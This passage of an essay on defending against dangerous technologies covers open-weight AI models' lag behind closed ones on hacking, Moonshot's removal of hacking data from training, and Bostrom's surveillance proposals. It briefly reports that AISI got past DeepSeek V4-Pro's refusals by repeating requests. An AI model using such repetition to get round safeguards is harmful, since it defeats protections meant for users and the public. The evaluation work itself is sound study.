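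In his January 2025 follow-up, he was less confident that acceleration would be enough if very capable AI arrived soon. He suggested making people legally liable for the harm their AI systems do. If that proved too weak, he wanted governments to be able to cut the world's available computing power by 90 to 99 percent for a year or two. Large AI chips would run only if several international bodies approved them every week.

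Critics object that nobody can reliably sort technologies into protective and dangerous ones, and sorting them by purpose does fail. A missile shield is meant to protect people, but it can give an opponent a reason to build more missiles. A program that predicts which mutations let a virus escape immunity could help a company choose next year's vaccine or help an attacker get around that vaccine. A tool for finding software flaws helps whichever side runs it first, attackers or defenders.

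A better test is how much an attacker would gain from having the technology. An attacker gains almost nothing from an air filter, a respirator or a sewage monitor, so funders can pay for those without a theory of all technology. The objection is much stronger against the other half of the proposal, which is to slow dangerous technologies. Misjudging a mask wastes some money, but a government that wrongly slows a new way of making vaccines could cause many deaths. This is a reason to put most of the effort into speeding up protection and to slow only a few technologies that are plainly dangerous.

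Governments have sometimes prepared for a threat in advance. After 2001 the United States bought enough smallpox vaccine for every American, although the virus no longer existed outside laboratories. The case was favourable because the germ was familiar and the vaccine was two centuries old. Even so, the government acted only after September 11 and the anthrax letters that followed. For a germ nobody has seen, there is no such obvious product to buy, and protection against it has received much less money.

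### Letting defenders go first

When a technology helps both attackers and defenders, defenders might still get it earlier, since the companies with the most computing power tend to reach new AI abilities first. Pilz and colleagues explain why that lead can last even though training keeps getting cheaper. The cost of training a model to a given standard on one image-recognition task fell from over $1,000 in 2017 to $5 in 2021. Falling costs have an "access effect", which lets more people afford a given ability, and a "performance effect", which lets the biggest spenders do more than before. The leading companies should therefore have something stronger by the time others acquire a dangerous ability.

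The defenders' lead matters less when models already perform nearly as well as possible. Once a model finds almost every flaw in a program, a better model cannot find many more, although a rich company could still run more copies. The lead can also end suddenly if someone steals the model or its developer publishes its weights.

For most people, the time available to defenders is roughly how long the best open-weight models take to match the best closed ones. In July 2026, *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), put this lag at four to seven months for hacking, down from six to ten through most of 2025. On 70 short tasks, the leading open model, GLM-5.2, matched closed models released four months earlier. On a simulated attack on a company network, which would take an expert about 20 hours, it got only as far as a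 closed model nearly seven months older. The simulation had no active defenders. Another open model, DeepSeek V4-Pro, occasionally refused requests, but AISI got past the refusals by asking again.

Other measures give similar or shorter gaps. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) estimated a lag of about 4.4 months from the length of the tasks that models can complete. Its doubling time for closed models is 5.5 months, so by the earlier formula the best closed model can handle tasks 2^(4.4/5.5), or 1.74, times as long as the best open model can. Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026) used a general index of ability and found that several leading open models were two to six months behind at release. Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot, was near the short end. Its weights became public on 4 November 2026, 64 days after the first closed model with the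 same score became publicly available. Companies may have had equally capable private models before that, which would give defenders with access to them more time.

K3.1 Pro was further behind on hacking. In December, AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reported that K3.1 Pro did about as well on three new simulated networks as a closed Anthropic model from June. AISI concluded that the gap between open and closed models had stayed roughly the same, but that openly available models had become much more capable.

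A few months is a short time for the work defenders have to do. Project Glasswing's first partners had Mythos Preview for about seven months before K3.1 Pro became available to everyone, but most of the open-source flaws Anthropic had reported by then had no confirmed fix. The mismatch is worse in biology, where the fastest new vaccine took eleven months and fitting air cleaners in most buildings would take years.

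Developers could lengthen the interval by making open models less dangerous, and Moonshot provides a rare measurement of how well this works. *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026) explains that the company noticed the model getting better at exploiting software flaws as training went on, although nobody had intended this. Moonshot therefore removed security-related material from two stages of training and kept the general coding tasks. It then tested the model on recently disclosed flaws in programs such as the Linux kernel, giving it the source code, a short hint and three attempts to take control.

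The results appear in Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*.

| Model | Share of flaws exploited |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3, the predecessor | 33.3% |
| K3.1 Pro without the removal | 90.5% |
| K3.1 Pro as released | 81% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, a rival open model | 85.7% |

New training added about 57 points, and the removal reversed 9.5 of them, or one sixth. Moonshot released the two models 99 days apart, so if the ability grew steadily in that time, the removal undid about 16 days of progress. A calculation based on the odds of success, which allows for gains being harder to make near the top of a scale, gives about 27 days. Even a delay of a few weeks may overstate the benefit, because an attacker could instead use DeepSeek's model, which did better on the same test. Like screening DNA orders, this kind of restraint works only if nearly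 every supplier practises it.

Moonshot AI also made the cuts late. Its *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes the model as a further-trained version of K3, so the company could not remove what K3 had already learned. Hacking may also be an especially hard skill to remove because so much of it is ordinary programming. Dangerous biology is easier to separate. In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), Kyle O'Brien and colleagues filtered text related to biological threats out of a small model's training data from the start, with little effect on its other abilities. The model still lacked the knowledge after they trained it further on 300 million word fragments of such text. An attacker could still give the model documents to read, but the result suggests that developers could remove dangerous biology considerably more effectively than Moonshot removed hacking.

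Moonshot did not try to remove the ability altogether. Its stated principle is that open models should not push hacking beyond what is already possible, and it says K3.1 Pro is behind closed models that had been public for at least three months. It also argues that open models help defenders, such as teams checking old software that is rarely reviewed for security. This is a fair point, because early-access schemes tend to favour large organisations and often leave out the people with the oldest systems. But three months is little warning for a hospital or water company that cannot patch every month.

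### Watching for the attacker

None of these measures would help much against Bostrom's "easy nukes", weapons that anyone could make and nobody could block. For such dangers he considered "preventive policing", which would stop people before they act, and much stronger global governance. The policing would need that governance because an attacker could otherwise work in any country that did not police its own people.

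Bostrom described an extreme version, the "high-tech panopticon", in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis*. Everyone would wear a tag around the neck with cameras and microphones. AI would analyse the recordings in real time and alert an officer to anything suspicious, and the officer could send help or the police. Bostrom knew how unpleasant this sounds, and gave the device the ironic name "freedom tag". He offered the 1scheme as an illustration of what might be necessary, but he thought it could make sense to develop some of the capacity in advance, since a dangerous discovery might leave no time to build it.

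Even an excellent system would flag many innocent people. Suppose that 800 of the world's eight billion people are preparing an attack, and that the system catches 99 percent of them but wrongly flags one innocent person in 10,000 each year. It would flag about 792 attackers and 800,000 innocent people, or roughly a thousand innocent people for every attacker. This might be tolerable in a world that faced destruction if officers quickly cleared nearly all of the innocent people, but not if officers had the power to detain people on suspicion.

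No government has used such policing only against mass murder. East Germany's secret police had about 90,000 employees and even more informers in a country of 16 million, and it spent much of its effort on ordinary dissent. AI would replace most of those employees and informers. That would make universal surveillance affordable, but it would also remove a safeguard, since employees sometimes refuse orders or leak them.

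A worldwide surveillance system would be harder to escape than any past dictatorship. The economist Bryan Caplan argued in *The Totalitarian Threat* (2008) that foreign rivals weakened totalitarian regimes because their prosperity showed the regimes' subjects that life could be better. A world government would have no rivals. He guessed that there was a 5 percent chance that a totalitarian world government would emerge within a thousand years and last for at least a thousand more. Surveillance can easily add more risk than it removes. If it cut the yearly chance of destruction from 0.3 to 0.1 percent but added a 0.3 percent yearly chance of permanent tyranny, the total risk would rise from 0.3 to 0.4 percent a year. Nobody knows the real figures, so Bostrom's argument is a much stronger case for studying the question than for building the system.

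Even forms of global governance that don't involve watching everyone have been hard to achieve. In 1946 the United States, then the only country with atomic bombs, proposed to put all dangerous nuclear work under an international authority and later give up its own weapons. The Soviet Union distrusted the order of those steps and refused, then tested its first bomb three years later. Later inspections were narrower and have worked tolerably well because they track uranium and plutonium instead of people.

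Buterin's weekly approvals for AI chips and the screening of DNA orders follow the same approach. Officials would watch a few manufacturers and their customers, and almost nobody else. Such controls threaten freedom much less than a camera around every neck, though whoever controlled the approvals for the world's AI chips would still have a lot of power. The controls also work only if the weapon needs something scarce, unlike a bomb made from glass, metal and a battery, or a copy of an AI model that somebody has already downloaded.
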